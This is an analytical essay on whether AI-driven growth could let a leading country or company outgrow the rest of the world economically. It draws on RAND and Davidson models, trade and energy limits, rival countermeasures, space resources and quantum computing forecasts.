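The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It lists published estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, most of them over about ten years, which range from about 1 to 45 percent. If AI raised American output by 45 percent and did nothing for anyone else, the American share of world output would go from 25 to 33 percent. The exception on the list is a 2001 paper by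 the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that growth could reach 45 percent a year if machines did every human task. If the leader grew at that rate and the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, its share would go from 25 to 99 percent in about 17 years. The Council mostly leaves that case out of its analysis, so its evidence is much stronger for AI making America richer than for AI making it dominant.

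### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma used the RAND model to study when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which the leader's gains reinforce one another so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance in time. The term doesn't imply that the leader can coerce others.

The model has two blocs, with gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and their hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, better AI is worth using more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower narrows the gaps by copying and by investing to catch up. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so a shortage of workers never limits the leader.

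In one of Sytsma's examples, the follower closes a fifth of each gap every year, but a 10-point gap in use adds 9 points a year to the gap in quality, and vice versa. If both gaps start at 10 points, each loses 2 points and gains 9 in the first year, so both widen. In a second example, both gaps shrink because the follower closes a quarter of each gap every year, while a 10-point gap in use adds only half a point to the gap in quality and a 10-point gap in quality adds one point to the gap in use. In general, if neither gap adds to itself and hardware is plentiful, the lead fades when the product of the two closing rates exceeds the product of the two feedback rates. These products are 0.2 × 0.2 and 0.9 × 0.9 in the first example, and 0.25 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.1 in the second.

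A shortage of chips slows the leader but doesn't necessarily stop the follower from falling further behind. With enough hardware, the gaps in the first example would double about once a year. If the leader can expand only as fast as its income pays for new hardware, they double about every four and a half years. Sytsma calls this kind of lead a hardware moat, because the follower earns too little to buy the hardware it would need to catch up.

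Only 82 of the 4,000 simulated runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years without an intelligence explosion, which in the model means a self-reinforcing quality gap. Of these, 80 did so through the hardware moat and two through wider use alone. In many other runs, incomes diverged more slowly, and the leader's averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without.

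Even in a model that favours divergence, economic dominance usually takes a decade or more. A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout. Nobody has measured the feedback rates, so Sytsma sampled them evenly between zero and one. The model represents a follower that catches up mainly through trade only indirectly, in the closing rates.

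### Trade and the need for a majority

Trade makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow together. In Davidson's accelerating model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the United States, with 25 percent of world output, stopped trading with other countries, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and grow three times as fast. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

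Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from 25 percent to more than 70. But Britain's rise took 400 years and never brought it close to a majority, and its share then fell. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The shares Davidson lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. South Korea and Taiwan would add a few points, but the bloc would still lose its majority if the European Union left.

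A bare majority of world output wouldn't give a bloc much of an advantage either. At 3 percent annual growth, a bloc with 50.5 percent of output is about eight months ahead of one with 49.5 percent, which is about as long as the American lead in AI models. For an eight-month lead to give the bloc 99 percent, output in both blocs would have to double about every five weeks.

These shares use market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, China's economy is already $11.7 trillion larger than America's, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). Purchasing power matters more for what a country can build at home, though market rates better show what it can buy abroad. The leader might also not be the United States. In the simulations of *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States stays ahead while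 AI assists workers, but China gains ground once AI agents produce things on their own, because the number of agents then matters more.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. If the leader had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterward. Its output would recover in 19 months if it doubled every year, and in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader might not even have to cut off trade, because the others would accept worse terms to avoid it. But a break might not reduce every country's output equally. A supplier like ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait a few months for the runner-up.

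The more serious obstacle is that the leader's own companies would want to sell their technology abroad. An American company that sold AI to a German manufacturer would raise its own profits and America's GDP but lower America's share of future world output, because Germany would learn from the product and could tax the factory. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to forbid many such sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Which company kept most of the profit would depend on competition among AI companies, since a single seller could charge far more than several rivals.

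Davidson thinks the coordinated effort needed to outgrow the rest of the world might come from a small group that had seized power, or from an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Members of such an alliance would have to worry about being left behind next, because once 51 of 100 equal partners have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting.

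### Energy, robots and rivals

If the leader grew by 30 percent a year for 25 years, its output would increase about 700-fold. If American energy use grew at the same rate, it would reach about 100 times what the whole world uses now. Forethought calculated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that there is enough sunlight for this, since people produce energy equal to only about 0.01 percent of what reaches Earth. A hundredfold increase would take the sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans. But today's solar panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so they would have to cover at least 25 million square kilometres, more than two and a half times the area of the United States. The country would need more efficient panels, a large area of ocean, or another source such as fusion. It might also need less energy, because the United States has more than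 halved the energy it uses per dollar of output since 1980.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) point out that the time until a growing economy uses up Earth's energy is inversely proportional to its growth rate. They think AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. If sunlight supplies 10,000 times what people use now, energy use would reach that limit in about 310 years at 3 percent annual growth and in about 66 years at 15 percent. A leader could get far ahead within 66 years, so the limit wouldn't prevent it from outgrowing other countries, but would mainly give them time to catch up afterward.

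The need to build robots and factories would limit growth sooner. Forethought considered production of a billion humanoid robots a year, about ten times the number of cars the world makes. A car weighs roughly ten times as much as a robot, so the total weight would be similar to that of the cars made now. Reaching that rate would take about 17 doublings of cumulative production, which is 17 years at one doubling a year but less than a year and a half at one a month.

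Davidson estimates that physical capital (factories, machines and robots) would double about once a year soon after AGI. This rate matters most in the extreme case of a single company trying to outgrow the world. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. With a doubling time of one year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later became somewhat more optimistic about the company's chances, because AI at the end of a software explosion would be far more capable than the first AGI and might build factories much faster.

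Rivals could act before a leader pulled far ahead. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which robot motors need. Sytsma simulated a follower that began restricting the leader's supplies and slowing its research when the leader's income reached five times its own. Strong measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. Persuading other countries to keep the leader's AI out of their markets prevented the gap in only 19 percent of runs without an explosion and under 1 percent of those with one.

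The United States and its partners could apply such measures to China more easily than China could apply them to the United States, because they control the most advanced chips. A follower in China's position could still use sabotage, and it would have years to see the danger coming. It might also stay independent simply by keeping its nuclear weapons. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's and roughly 1,000 times that of North Korea, but Washington can't dictate to either country. But a country with 99 percent of world output could eventually afford the huge numbers of interceptors and sensors that a disarming strike would require. Economic growth would then lead to dominance by making such a strike possible, and the country's rivals would have a strong reason to act before it was ready.

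### Claiming what nobody owns

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If one country could collect most of the rest, it would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined.

A country with 60 percent of world output might only be able to claim 60 percent of the resources in space, especially if others saw what was happening and launched their own collectors. Going into space would then not create dominance, but it could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a leader reached 90 percent of world output and then ran into the limits of what technology can do. Other countries would normally catch up. But if the leader had meanwhile claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, the others would have the same technology and only a ninth as much energy.

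The process might also favour whoever starts first, for example if the first solar collectors could build more from asteroid material. Davidson considers that plausible but leaves it open. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't clearly settle who may collect sunlight there, and a dominant country might ignore it. This argument depends on the leader staying ahead long enough to build an industry in space, so a lead of months would matter only if robots were already multiplying very quickly.

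### What quantum computing would add

Published estimates of the economic value of quantum computing are far too small to suggest that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, even though most come from companies with a reason to be optimistic. Oxford Economics' *Quantum Computing could boost UK productivity and GDP growth* (2025) predicts that quantum computing could make the British economy up to 7 percent more productive by 2045, worth £212 billion. IBM and Oxford Quantum Circuits, which both build quantum computers, commissioned the research. The British government repeated the figure in Parliament in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The full report, Oxford Economics' *Ensuring that the UK can capture the benefits of quantum computing* (2025), puts the first gains in 2034 at the earliest and the gain in 2055 at 8.3 percent at most.

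A 7 percent gain spread over the 11 years from 2034 to 2045 adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. From 2045 to 2055 the addition falls to about 0.1 points. In these forecasts, the economy becomes somewhat larger and then grows at almost its old rate, which matches the single jump in capability rather than growth that feeds itself. A country with a quarter of world output would end up with 26.3 percent if it got the whole 7 percent gain and no other country gained anything. Even if it kept growing 0.6 points a year faster than everyone else, it would need more than 900 years to reach 99 percent of world output.

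Worldwide estimates lead to the same conclusion. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) puts the expected value of quantum computing to companies at $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion by 2035, about 1 to 2 percent of this year's world output. If the United States captured all $2.7 trillion, its share of world output would rise by less than two percentage points. McKinsey also concedes that the return on investment is hard to quantify for now because most applications are still experimental.

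In *Quantum Is Getting Real. CEOs Need to Shape Where It Creates Value*, Langione, Park and colleagues (2026) estimate quantum computing's long-term value at $450 billion to $850 billion, under 1 percent of world output. An earlier study by their firm, the Boston Consulting Group, put the value at up to $3.5 trillion once the technology matures. They expect companies to spend $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year on quantum computing by 2030. They also warn that useful algorithms are arriving more slowly than hardware, so by the early 2030s engineers may have built extremely powerful machines with few practical uses.

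All these forecasts could be too low if a quantum computer led to something like a room-temperature superconductor. Such a discovery could be worth trillions of dollars, but once the material was on sale, other countries could analyse it and learn to make it. The benefits of the machines also spread, because private companies mostly rent time on them through the cloud. McKinsey found European companies ahead in putting quantum computing to use, although American companies have built many of the best machines.
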